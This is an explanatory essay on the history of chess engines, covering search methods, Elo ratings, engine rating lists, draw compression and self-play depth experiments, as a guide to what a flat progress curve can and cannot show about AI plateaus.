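# What the history of chess engines teaches about forecasting AI plateaus

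## Chess engines, Elo ratings and three meanings of a plateau

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reaches. The early engines, from the 1950s on, played like beginners. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and free engines on ordinary computers now play far better than any human. For decades developers and hobbyists have rated engines on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. Few other parts of artificial intelligence have such a long record of comparable measurements, and over that time many people forecast that the ratings would stop rising. We can now compare those forecasts with what happened, which is useful because people are making similar forecasts about large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

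Most of the chess forecasts turned on what an engine gains from a faster computer, so the mechanics of search come first.

### How an engine chooses a move

The basic design of chess engines goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he pointed out that a machine could in principle play perfectly by listing every sequence of moves to the end of the game, then working backwards. In practice, there are far too many sequences to list. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

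Shannon got around this by having the program look a limited distance ahead and then apply an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position numerically without searching further. His example counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts Black's total from White's. Many current engines score positions with NNUE, a small neural network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

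The engine then works back from the scores, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. This procedure is called minimax. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine final positions. Black's best replies hold White to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

Programmers count search depth in plies, one ply being a move by one side. If every position offers W moves, a search D plies deep ends in W^D positions, so each extra ply multiplies the work by about W. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) puts the chess average at about 35 moves, which gives 1.5 million final positions at four plies and 1.8 billion at six. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses a simpler example with ten moves per ply, which gives 10,000 final positions at four plies and a million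 at six.

Alpha-beta pruning removes much of this work without changing the answer. Go back to Shannon's nine positions. The engine has examined White's first move and knows that it secures +1. It turns to the second move, and suppose that the first reply it tries scores −7. Black could choose that reply, so White's second move is worth −7 at best and the remaining two replies cannot rescue it. The engine skips them. (Alpha and beta are the two bounds it carries along, the scores that each side can already be sure of.)

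The saving depends on trying good moves early. Marsland gives the best case, proved by Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore, in which the engine always tries the best move first and has to examine only W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1 final positions, where the brackets round D/2 up and down. For 35 moves and six plies, that is 85,749 positions instead of 1.8 billion. The engine can therefore search roughly twice as deep with the same effort. The work still grows exponentially, because each further ply multiplies it by about the square root of 35, or nearly 6. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* also gives a multiplier of about 6 for well-ordered cutoffs in real chess positions.

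To get below that figure, engines take risks. With late move reductions, an engine ranks the moves, searches the top few to full depth and gives the rest a shallower look. Regan credits this technique with bringing the multiplier under 2. Stockfish is an open-source engine that Marco Costalba launched in 2008, according to Stockfish's *About* page, and its pruning is especially aggressive: the Stockfish team puts the multiplier for version 15.1 at about 1.5 in deep searches. The price is that the engine discards more than 90% of moves and sometimes misses a short checkmate that a plain search would find. On *Useful data*, a page of test results, the developers report that Stockfish 9 examined 208 million positions to reach a nominal depth of 30 from the starting position. Stockfish 17 needed 6.3 million. (The two depths are not quite the same thing, since the newer version leaves out more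 along the way.)

The multiplier also determines how much deeper an engine can search with more compute, the amount of calculation it spends on a move. If each ply multiplies the work by b, doubling the compute adds log 2 / log b plies. That is about 0.2 of a ply when b is 35, 0.4 when it is 6, and 1.7 when it is 1.5. Each doubling therefore deepens the search by the same amount, which is why people in computer chess talk about Elo per doubling, the rating points an engine gains when its compute per move doubles.

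### The Elo scale

The Elo system turns a rating difference into an expected score, with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from the international chess federation, sets out the standard formula. For a player rated d points above the opponent it reads:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When d is 0, the power of ten equals 1 and the expected score is 0.5. When d is 200, the power is about 0.316 and the expected score is about 0.76. When d is 400, the power is 0.1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, which is equivalent to odds of ten to one. Solving the formula for d shows that a player who scores a share s of the points in a match has performed 400 × log10(s/(1 − s)) Elo points above the opponent.

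The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 1,000 to every rating on a list would leave its predictions unchanged, so each list needs a reference point, and the Stockfish team warns against comparing ratings from different pools of opponents. On the human scale, Regan gives 2200 as the informal threshold for a master and 2500 as the requirement for a grandmaster, and Magnus Carlsen holds the record at 2882. FIDE compressed this scale in March 2024 because game results had drifted away from the official table.

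In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg tested the Elo formula against about 2.1 million human games and nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900. The formula predicted both sets of results reasonably well, but human underdogs scored somewhat better than predicted and engine underdogs somewhat worse. A 200-point gap between two engines therefore means something slightly different from a 200-point gap between two people.

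### Hardware gain and software gain

An engine's rating can rise because the machine got faster (hardware gain) or because the program got better on the same machine (software gain). A graph of ratings over time mixes the two. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, traced computer chess from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences that machines could explore grew ten-millionfold. That is about 23 doublings, so a gain of 1,900 points works out to roughly 80 Elo per doubling. But this calculation assumes the whole gain came from raw search, and Moravec also lists a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better-adjusted scoring.

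Developers separate the effects of hardware and software by varying one and holding the other fixed. To measure the effect of hardware, they play a program against a copy of itself and give one side extra thinking time, which has the same effect as a faster processor. *Useful data* reports a match in which Stockfish, with eight times its usual one minute per game, won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5 against a copy with the usual time. That is a gain of 218 Elo points from three doublings of thinking time, or about 73 per doubling. To measure the effect of software, the developers played versions 7 to 15 against each other with equal time. Version 15 was between 555 and 661 points stronger than version 7, depending on the openings used.

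The division is less clean than these two tests suggest, because some software improvements help more on faster machines. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much thinking time to match Stockfish 17 in games at ten seconds a side, and about 16 times as much at a minute a side. The newer program's advantage, measured by the compute it replaces, therefore grew with the compute available. Because of such scale-dependent gains, any estimate of how much progress came from software has to specify how much compute the programs had.

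### Three things "plateau" can mean

People who say chess engines have reached, or will reach, a plateau may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One claim is that compute has diminishing returns, meaning each doubling adds fewer points than the last. This happens in chess. In matches between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17, with openings that favour one side, giving the older version eight times the thinking time improved its result by 183 points from a baseline of ten seconds a side, and by 118 points from a baseline of one minute. The gain per doubling fell from 61 points to 39. An engine with diminishing returns can still improve every year if its compute grows fast enough or its programmers keep finding better methods.

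A claim of a plateau may instead mean that the yearly gain falls towards zero. That gain depends partly on how the engine responds to compute, but also on how fast compute grows. If an engine gains exactly 70 points with every doubling of compute, its program never changes, and compute doubles every two years, its rating climbs 35 points a year, or 700 points in twenty years. If the doublings then slow to one every four years, the yearly gain drops to 17.5 points and the next twenty years add only 350. Somebody looking at a graph of rating against date would see the line bend and might well conclude that deeper search had stopped helping, even though each doubling still adds 70 points and only the growth of compute has slowed.

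The same graph can also mislead in the other direction, by staying straight while the return on compute falls. Suppose the value of a doubling in compute drops from 70 points to 35 just as doublings start to come every year instead of every two years. The rating still rises by 35 points a year. Software gains can hide a fall in the same way. Actual yearly gains had not reached zero in 2026. The Stockfish team measured version 18 at up to 46 points above version 17, and version 19, released that September, at up to 44 points above version 18.

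Finally, the measure itself may stop registering improvement. In chess, the main cause is draws. Berg found that the share of draws between equally rated engines rose from 46% to 84% as their ratings rose. The Stockfish team gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly stronger, but it scored only 58.5%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of about 60 points. Without the draws, the same results would imply a lead of about 390.

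Regan describes an argument that this squeeze ends in a hard ceiling. Suppose a strong engine could draw some fixed share of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. If the share is 10%, the engine always scores at least 5%, and no opponent can earn a rating more than about 510 points above it by playing it. If the share is 50%, the limit is about 190 points. Regan thought the ceiling might be close in chess. According to rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, a page by the makers of the Rebel engine, some people in the 1990s wrongly predicted a much earlier limit, with all games drawn once the top engines searched 14 plies deep.

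A shrinking number is not enough to tell which of these things has happened. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, wrote that doubling an engine's speed used to bring about 70 points and now brings top engines almost none. The matches between Stockfish 14 and 17, which used the same engines and thinking times with two kinds of opening, suggest that the choice of openings explains part of the fall. Starting from a minute a side, each doubling of thinking time gave the older version 39 points when games began from lopsided positions, but only about 21 when they began from ordinary ones, where far more games were drawn. Openings do not explain all of the fall, since the gain per doubling shrank with longer thinking times from both kinds of opening.

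Stockfish can no longer be meaningfully rated against humans. To place it on the FIDE scale, a person would have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins, which the Stockfish team considers almost impossible.

### Landmark programs

The release date of Stockfish 12 comes from the Chessprogramming wiki.

| Year | Program | Landmark | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | Plays a full game, on an IBM 704 | Thompson and colleagues |
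| 1967 | Mac Hack | First program to enter a tournament | Thompson and colleagues |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | Loses a match to the international master David Levy | Regan |
| Early 1980s | Cray Blitz and Belle | First provisional ratings above 2200 | Regan |
| 1988 | HiTech | First program recognised as passing 2400 | Regan |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | First to beat a grandmaster in regulation play | Regan |
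| 1997 | Deep Blue | Beats Garry Kasparov in a match | Regan |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Beats Vladimir Kramnik in a match | Regan |
| 2008 | Stockfish 1.0 | First release | Stockfish |
| 2017 | AlphaZero | Favours evaluation over search depth | Thompson and colleagues |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | First Stockfish release with NNUE | Chessprogramming wiki |
| 2026 | Stockfish 19 | Up to 44 Elo above Stockfish 18 | Stockfish |

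## What the rating lists show, and where they stop measuring

The longest continuous record of engine strength comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF, its Swedish initials). Johan Enroth founded its forerunner in 1979, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF*, and the association has rated chess computers since 1984. Another large record is the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which a small group of hobbyists has kept up for about twenty years. Both groups play engines against each other and convert the scores into Elo ratings, but they treat hardware in opposite ways, which affects what a flat stretch on either list can mean.

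### How the testers arrive at a rating

SSDF plays slow games, with two hours for each side's first 40 moves and an hour for every 20 after that, and runs each engine on its own PC (Chessprogramming wiki, *Engine Rating Lists*). A new engine usually plays 40-game matches against a handful of engines already on the list. Stockfish 16 joined in December 2023 with 200 games, and Sandin (2023) lists the result of each match in *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*. Stockfish 16 drew 20–20 with both Lc0 (a neural-network engine that runs on a graphics card) and Dragon Komodo 3.3, and beat an older Dragon by 21–19, Booot 7.1 by 26–14 and Stockfish 8 by 28–12. SSDF often lets engines use their own opening books (files of prepared first moves), as it did for Arasan and Wasp in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), so the rating reflects the book as well as the engine.

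An engine's rating is calculated from its score and the strength of its opponents. On the list that SSDF (2020) dated 11 July 2020, Stockfish 11 had scored 76% in 330 games against opponents with an average rating of 3354. Under the Elo formula, a 76% score implies a lead of 200 points, or a rating of 3554, close to the published 3558. The margin of error was wide, with a 95% interval from 3516 to 3606 (*The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12*, 2020). By the end of 2023, the unchanged program had played 120 more games, its average opponent was stronger, and its overall score had fallen to 70%. Its rating was then 3529.

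SSDF rates each program on a particular machine. In 2023 the association tested on a PC with an eight-core AMD Ryzen 7 1800X and on an older one with an Intel Q6600. Arasan 23.4 rated 3523 on the newer machine and 3444 on the older one, a difference of 79 points, while the two ratings for The Baron 3.45 differed by only 28. SSDF has replaced its machines several times over the decades, so the ratings at the top of its list have risen because of both faster hardware and better software.

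CCRL removes most of the effect of faster hardware from its ratings. Its testers use their own computers but adjust the time limits so that every game is equivalent to one on an Intel i7-4770K, a processor from 2013. They calculate the adjustment by timing Stockfish 10 on each machine (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). On the blitz list, each side gets the equivalent of two minutes plus a second per move, and games start from a shared opening book. Some entries run on eight processor cores and others on one, so compute is not perfectly equal, but a faster PC doesn't give an engine an advantage. CCRL (2026) calculated its 16 May list from 1.96 million games by 2,782 programs.

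SSDF based its reference point on tournament games between computers and Swedish players. CCRL publishes its time limits, hardware and openings with each list, but no link to human play. In *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist*, Pohl (2026) stopped using the name Elo on the grounds that no realistic human figure exists for engines this strong. Pohl instead uses "Celo", for computer Elo, and sets the scale by fixing Stockfish 17.1 at 3854.

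### The record from 1984 to 2026

The SSDF list begins with the Novag Super Constellation, a dedicated chess computer with a 4 MHz chip. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts its 1984 rating at 1631. In 2006 Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, passing Kasparov's 2851, then the highest human rating, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The top rating in July 2020 was Stockfish 11's 3558. That is a rise of 1,927 points in 36 years, or about 54 a year. The average was 58 points a year before 2006 and 47 after.

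AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies progress, also checked the record for sudden jumps. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the group took the best SSDF rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, assumed a straight-line trend, and expressed any jump as the number of years of ordinary progress it was worth. A ten-year jump would have needed a leap of roughly 500 points. The group found none of that size, and only one that it considered notable, a four-year jump in 2008. (The ratings came from Wikipedia, and AI Impacts did not verify them.)

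Even the 2008 jump was partly due to a change of hardware. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), quoted by AI Impacts, explains that SSDF moved some of its programs from a 1,200 MHz Athlon to the much faster Q6600 just as Deep Rybka 3 took the lead from Rybka 2.3.1. CCRL and a similar list, CEGT, jumped at around the same time without changing hardware, so the new program must account for some of the gain. But the average program on the SSDF list also gained 120 points, which is roughly how much larger SSDF's jump was than the jumps on the other lists. In the discussion under *A closer look at chess scalings*, the poster dismisses the whole jump as an artefact that similar lists lack, but Grace's comparison with CCRL and CEGT suggests that part of it was real.

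Because the SSDF ratings had no large jumps, extending their trend a few years ahead would usually have given a forecast close to the actual ratings. However, the test was only for large jumps, so it could not have detected a gradual slowdown.

After 2020 the SSDF line nearly flattens. Lc0 led the list of December 2023 with 3586, just 28 points above the leading rating of July 2020. Stockfish 16 stood at 3582, only 53 points above Stockfish 11, which was five major versions older, and their margins of error overlapped. The Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates successive versions of Stockfish at three time limits, puts version 16 above version 11 by 357, 224 and 181 points. Those gains include the switch to NNUE in version 12. Without this second record, the SSDF ratings would look very much like a plateau.

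The top of CCRL's blitz list had also become crowded by May 2026. Stockfish 17.1 led with 3792, the tenth engine had 3752, and more than thirty engines were within 90 points of the lead. Torch was second, 7 points behind, a gap smaller than the margin of error for either engine (10 points for Stockfish and 14 for Torch). The order of the leaders also depends on the kind of chess. In September 2026 Banks listed Reckless 8 points ahead of Stockfish 18 at Fischer random chess, where the back-rank pieces start on shuffled squares, but 7 points behind it at Chess324, a milder form of shuffling. CCRL was just starting to test the newly released Stockfish 19.

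### When the whole scale slips

In August 2000 SSDF cut every rating on its list by 100 points, though no engine had become weaker. *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003) reprints the explanation that its chairman at the time, Thoralf Karlsson, gave for the cut. SSDF had tied its list to tournament games against Swedish players since 1984, and had sometimes discarded older games because people had since learned to exploit the programs' weaknesses. From the summer of 1991 the list's overall level was based on 337 games played between 1987 and 1991, and SSDF had been unable to arrange more. By the late 1990s the best programs were doing worse against people than their ratings implied.

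Karlsson could not say why. Swedish national ratings might differ from international ones, people might have learned how to play against computers, or ratings based on games between computers might be spread too widely. For example, suppose each new generation of engines gains 70 rating points in games against the previous one, but only 60 in games against people. After ten generations, the newest engines' ratings will be 100 points too high, even though every match result is genuine.

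SSDF's cut to the ratings was a rough correction, based on about 100 games between computers and people from 1997 to 2000. The people had an average rating below 2400, only two of the events involved very strong players, and Karlsson had to estimate how much the different hardware mattered. Sonas, a chess statistician, thought the ratings kept drifting upwards after the cut.

The cut equaled nearly two years of progress at the average pace of 54 points a year. Someone who did not know about it could mistake the dip in the graph for a stall.

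Ratings can also drift downwards. In August 2025 Yves De Billoëz, an engine author, wrote in a discussion of CCRL's latest update that one of the engines on the blitz list was losing about 5 points every few months, although the version had not changed. He suspected that strong newcomers were lowering the other engines' ratings. But a comparison with the January list showed that engines around 2700 had mostly gained points, while those below 1600 had mostly lost points and those above 2700 had lost a little. Such drift hardly affects a comparison between two engines tested in the same year against the same opponents, but it matters much more for comparisons across decades or between engines and people.

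### The ceiling that draws impose

Drift moves the scale, while draws compress it. In Regan's argument for a hard ceiling, an engine that can always draw a share d of its games holds any opponent to a score of 1 − d/2 at most. The Elo formula turns that into a general limit:

maximum lead = 400 × log10((2 − d)/d)

| Share of games the engine can always draw | Opponent's best possible score | Maximum lead |
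|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 191 points |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 89 points |
| 0.90 | 55% | 35 points |
| 0.99 | 50.5% | 3 points |

A perfect player could therefore meet an engine that draws nine games in ten and come out only 35 points ahead.

The argument's weak point is that nobody knows d. This value has to hold against every possible opponent, including engines nobody has built, but a rating list only records draws against existing ones. Regan adds that an engine might have to choose slightly inferior moves at random to keep its guarantee, because otherwise an opponent that could predict its moves could prepare a win and repeat it. Regan also expects more room for improvement in Go, where games last longer and a tiny margin separates a win from a loss.

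Past draw rates would have been a poor guide to d. In the TalkChess forum post *CCRL draw percentage?*, clumma counted draws in 49% of the CCRL games of Komodo 8, a top engine of 2014, and in 57% of those of Stockfish 6, from 2015. Taking 49% as a guaranteed share of draws would have put the ceiling about 195 points above Komodo 8. On the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish 18 is rated between 348 and 521 points above Stockfish 8, which appeared two years after Komodo 8. The comparison is loose because it uses two lists and the ratings do not come from a direct match, but it suggests that later engines found ways to win positions that the engines of 2014 could only draw.

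The lists show that draws increasingly compress the ratings towards the top. On CCRL's blitz list of May 2026, engines rated around 2700 drew about a quarter of their games. Around 3400 the share was a little over half, and among the top ten it ranged from 75% to 90%. Stockfish 17.1 scored 62.2% over 3,086 games and drew 74.8% of them, so it won about 765 and lost about a dozen. Its opponents were rated 76 points lower on average. If a successor turned all of those losses into draws, its score would rise to about 62.4%, a gain of between one and two Elo points. To gain more against the same field, it would have to win games that Stockfish 17.1 drew.

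Further down the rating lists, large gains are still common. In CEGT's 2025 tests of new versions, Stockfish 17.1 gained 17 points over version 17, and Torch 4 gained 23 over its predecessor. Bitbit, rated about 3210, gained 126 points, and Lynx, rated about 3160, gained 75. This is consistent with rating differences being compressed at the top, but weaker engines are also easier to improve, because their programmers can adopt methods that the leaders have already tried.

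### Unbalanced openings and game pairs

Testers now avoid many draws by starting games from positions where one side is already in trouble. Pohl uses 500 openings, each six moves long, that engines score at 1.20 to 1.29 pawns in White's favour. That is close to the border between a draw and a win, so a small difference in skill can decide whether White wins or Black draws. In a tournament of 120,000 games among 16 top engines, which Pohl completed in January 2026, White won 49.7% of the games, Black won 0.8% and the remaining 49.5% were draws.

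Such an opening would be unfair if the engines played it only once, so each pair of engines plays it twice and swaps colours. If the stronger engine wins with White and draws with Black, it wins the two games by 1½ to ½. If both engines win with White, or neither does, the score is tied and the opening's advantage cancels out.

Joost VandeVondele, a maintainer of Stockfish, suggested going further and counting each pair as a single win, loss or tie. Suppose the stronger engine wins 20 of 100 pairs by 1½–½, loses 5 by the same score and ties 75. Scored game by game, it has 107.5 points out of 200, or 53.75%, a lead of 26 Elo points. Scored pair by pair, the same games give it 57.5 out of 100, a lead of 52 Elo points.

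Pohl published both versions. A Stockfish build from 10 January 2026 stood 22 points above Stockfish 17.1 when scored by games, and the whole field spanned 209 points. When scored by pairs, the lead was 68 points and the field spanned 519. Both versions measure the same progress, but scoring by pairs separates the engines more reliably over the same number of games. Pohl estimates that it increases the gaps between engines by a factor of 2 to 2.5 and the margin of error by only about 1.4.

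Another approach is to ignore draws. In the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, one participant calls this "WILO", for wins and losses, and argues that WILO gains, unlike ordinary Elo gains, do not shrink in longer games. The same participant estimates that doubling an Elo gain measured from openings near the border between win and draw gives roughly the WILO gain. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder had Stockfish 18 play 3,000 fast games against Stockfish 15, and it won 916, lost 142 and drew 1,942. Counting draws as half a point gives it a lead of 92 Elo points, and leaving them out gives about 324. But leaving them out discards most of the games. On a list without draws that Schröder posted in the forum thread, Stockfish 13 had a margin of error of 51 points, and a newer development version was rated 39 points lower, with a margin of 83.

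Unbalanced openings only delay the point at which rating lists can no longer separate the top engines. If two perfect players played an opening twice, swapping sides, White would win both games or both would be drawn, so the pair would end in a tie. An opening separates two engines only while at least one of them can still misplay it, so testers will have to keep looking for harder ones.

### Stockfish 18, 46 points or almost none

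Test results differ on how much Stockfish 18 improved on version 17, and the choice of openings accounts for much of the difference. In the Stockfish team's own tests, version 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17 and won four times as many game pairs as it lost. The Computer Chess Index, which uses ordinary eight-move openings, had it ahead by 31, 10 and 27 points at its three time limits. At the second time limit, version 18 had the same rating, 3627, as version 17.1, a minor update from March 2025.

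Much the same had happened one release earlier. The Stockfish team reported that version 17 was up to 46 points stronger than version 16 and won up to 4.5 times as many game pairs as it lost. Early results from CEGT (2024) showed a lead of 5 points after 1,800 games, and the Computer Chess Index shows leads of 7, 10 and 17 points.

A little arithmetic shows how one engine can produce such different figures. Suppose it always wins four pairs for each one it loses, and every decided pair ends 1½–½. The Elo gain, scored in the ordinary way by games, then depends on how many pairs are tied:

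| Pairs tied | Pairs won | Pairs lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 35.2% | 8.8% | 46 points |
| 80% | 16% | 4% | 21 points |
| 95% | 4% | 1% | 5 points |

In each row the new version is just as dominant in the pairs that produce a winner. With sharp openings there are many such pairs and the gain comes to 46 points, while with quiet ones it shrinks to 5. (Real engines would not keep exactly the same four-to-one ratio with every set of openings, so this is only a guide to the size of the effect.)

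Openings are unlikely to explain the whole gap. "Up to 46" is the best of several test results, and it comes from matches against the previous version. Engines tend to gain more against their own predecessors than against a mixed field. Pohl's tournament helps to separate these influences because it combines unbalanced openings with 15 different opponents. In that tournament, the build of 10 January, three weeks older than Stockfish 18, led version 17.1 by 22 points. That is about half the official figure, though Pohl's baseline was also a little stronger than the official one. So the official number is probably a generous estimate of what version 18 gained against engines in general, and the zero on the Computer Chess Index is too low.

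Stockfish 19 appeared on 5 September 2026, according to *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) from NCM, a site that tests development builds. In the Stockfish team's tests, it gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. Version 17 came 14 months after version 16, version 18 came nearly 17 months after that, and version 19 took only seven. The official gains for these three versions therefore work out to about 39, 33 and 73 points a year. These are best-case figures from separate matches, and adding them together would overstate the total, but they show no sign that the yearly gain is falling towards zero.

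The pair results are less encouraging. When the team released Stockfish 15 in 2022, it reported a lead of 36 points over version 14 and nine times as many pairs won as lost. The ratio has since fallen to 4.5, then 4, then a little over 3. Each release may now bring a smaller improvement, and version 19 had much less development time than the two before it. The openings or time limits may also have changed, and both affect how often the weaker engine wins a pair. Without common test conditions, the ratios are not enough to establish whether the improvements are shrinking.

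### What a flat list can establish

A flat rating list is good evidence for only one of the three meanings of a plateau, that the measure has stopped registering improvement, and even then it needs supporting evidence. The case is strong when engines that look equal on the list draw most of their games but show a difference in strength when tested from other openings. Both were true of the top engines in 2026. Stockfish 17.1 lost about one game in 250 on CCRL's blitz list, and Pohl's pairs showed a clear difference between it and a build only nine months newer.

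A flat rating list can support the claim that yearly gains have fallen towards zero if the list still has room to register progress. That requires moderate draw rates, margins of error smaller than a typical year's gain, and ratings that stay flat when testers switch to unbalanced openings. SSDF's list from 2020 to 2023 doesn't meet these conditions. Its margins of error at the top were mostly between 25 and 50 points, and over the same period the Computer Chess Index recorded gains of at least 181 points for Stockfish alone.

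A flat rating list provides almost no evidence about diminishing returns from compute. CCRL gives every engine the same processor speed by design, so its list doesn't measure what a faster computer would add. SSDF did change its hardware, but often at the same time as new programs arrived, as in 2008. Its Ryzen 1800X was already in use in July 2020 and was still the faster of its two machines at the end of 2023. In January 2024 Vincent Lejeune, a forum member, asked Sandin about an upgrade and estimated that a newer Ryzen would be about four times as fast. SSDF's engines therefore got no extra compute from hardware during the list's flat years, so we can't use those years to estimate how much two more doublings in speed would have raised their ratings.

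## Self-play experiments on deeper search

Rating lists mix the effects of search, programming and hardware. To measure the effect of deeper search alone, researchers had to keep the program fixed and change only the depth. This also let them test an earlier forecast of a plateau. In the forum thread *Modern Computer Chess Theory*, a participant named Don recalls that people in the 1970s expected little improvement from searching beyond 7 or 8 plies. If they had been right, faster computers would soon have added little to engines' strength.

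### From tournament results to self-play

Early estimates came from tournaments. In 1978 the computer scientist Monty Newborn compared the number of positions that different programs searched in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move, with their competition results. He suggested that doubling the speed of a brute-force program, one that examines every move, adds about 100 rating points. If each extra ply multiplies the work by 5.5, it requires log 5.5 / log 2, or 2.46, doublings of speed, so Newborn's rule predicts a gain of roughly 250 points per ply.

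This method is flawed because the programs differed in more than speed. A team that built a faster machine may also have written a better evaluation function, in which case comparing the programs would overstate the effect of search.

Self-play avoids this. The experimenter limits one copy of a program to a depth of, say, five plies and another to six, has them play a series of games, and converts the score to an Elo difference. The experimenter then repeats the match with six plies against seven, seven against eight, and so on. If every ply is worth the same, the deeper version should score about the same in each match. If returns diminish, the deeper version's score should fall as the depth increases.

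Heinz (2000) points out in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* that "fixed depth" can mean two things. In theory, every line of play stops at exactly the same ply. In practice, most programs apply the limit only to the main search, and still search some lines further and cut others short. An extra ply may therefore improve play more in one experiment than in another. Gains in self-play also may not carry over in full to games against other opponents. The two copies of the program share the same misjudgements, so only depth can separate them, and Heinz treats the size of self-play rating gaps as an unresolved question.

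### Belle's twenty-game matches

Ken Thompson ran the first such experiments with Belle, a special-purpose chess machine that was then the world computer champion. In the experiment published in 1982, he played versions of Belle that searched three to eight plies deep against each other, pairing versions one ply apart in 20-game matches. The average gain was 246 rating points per ply, almost exactly what Newborn's rule predicts. The following year, Thompson and Joe Condon published a larger experiment in which every version from four to nine plies played 20 games against every other, 300 games in all. The average gain was 217 points per ply.

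Condon and Thompson reported that Newborn's rule held between four and six plies, but that ratings grew more slowly than predicted at greater depths. Newborn later said the gains fell off above a rating of about 2000. In the same 300 games, Heinz sees a faint hint of diminishing returns from six plies onwards, while Regan puts the start beyond depth seven.

Two results from the first experiment show how little its games could establish. The four-ply version of Belle scored 16 points out of 20 (80%) against the three-ply version, and the five-ply version scored 14½ out of 20 (72.5%) against the four-ply version. In Elo terms, the fourth ply was worth 241 points and the fifth only 168, which looks like a steep decline.

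Heinz gives the standard error of a score share s over n games as √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 80% over 20 games, the standard error is 0.089, so the 95% range is about 62% to 98%.

| Match | Deeper side's score | Elo gain | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 plies against 3 | 16/20 | 241 | 90 to 640 |
| 5 plies against 4 | 14½/20 | 168 | 20 to 430 |

The ranges are approximate with so few games, and draws would narrow them somewhat. But the two scores differ by only 7.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 13 points. If the two plies had been worth the same, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large more than half the time.

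The second experiment gave each version 100 games instead of 20 or 40, but many were mismatches. At 200 points per ply, the nine-ply Belle should score 99.7% against the four-ply one, so 20 games between them are almost no help in telling whether the true gap is 900 points or 1,100. The bend in the curve may have been real, but Thompson had too few games to establish it.

A later objection is that people like Thompson mistook a logarithmic curve for a plateau. Suppose every ply adds 250 points and takes 5.5 times as much computing as the one before. On a graph of rating against computing time, the step from eight plies to nine takes up more than 80% of the horizontal axis but adds the same 250 points as the step from three to four. The curve appears to flatten even though each doubling of computing time still adds the same number of points.

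The objection applies well to how people described the results. In an oral history recorded in 2005, Thompson called the relationship "asymptotic", but added that Belle was still on the steep part and that nobody could tell where it would level off. The objection applies less well to the 1983 data. Condon and Thompson compared ratings with depth, and on that scale a logarithmic law gives a straight line, so a bend would mean that each doubling really did raise the rating by less. Even then, shrinking gains would not imply a nearby ceiling, and Thompson does not seem to have tested other shapes of curve or returned to the subject with faster machines.

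### The dispute of 1990

By 1990 two groups at Carnegie Mellon University had built chess machines that played at about master strength or better, but the groups drew opposite conclusions about what deeper search would bring.

Hans Berliner's team, which had built Hitech, made a second program, Lotech, with a simpler evaluation function to separate the effects of search and chess knowledge. According to Arsenault's *Suggested chess experiment* (1999), a newsgroup thread to which the programmer Robert Hyatt contributed a summary, Lotech's evaluation covered material, central placement of the pieces and pawn structure, but not king safety or other finer points. The team made six versions of each program, with search depths from four to nine plies, and played every version against every other in 16-game matches, for a total of 1,056 games.

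Hyatt also posted some of the individual results. When both programs searched to the same depth, Hitech beat Lotech 12–4 at four plies, at five and at six. That 75% score corresponds to 191 Elo points, so the extra knowledge was worth about one extra ply of search. Lotech at five plies drew 8–8 with Hitech at four, and Lotech at six plies lost only 6½–9½ to Hitech at five.

Berliner and colleagues nevertheless concluded that small increases in depth could not overcome a gap in knowledge once it had opened. In their abstract, which Regan quotes, they observed that earlier projections had repeatedly overestimated the gains from search and predicted that deeper search without more knowledge would not lead to World Championship level chess "in any foreseeable time". This prediction went well beyond their data. Hitech gained an average of 195 points per ply and Lotech gained 232, and Heinz found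 signs of limited diminishing returns from six plies but no clear trend at higher depths. Lotech's larger gain, taken at face value, would mean that deeper search was slowly closing the knowledge gap, although matches of 16 games are too short to show that either.

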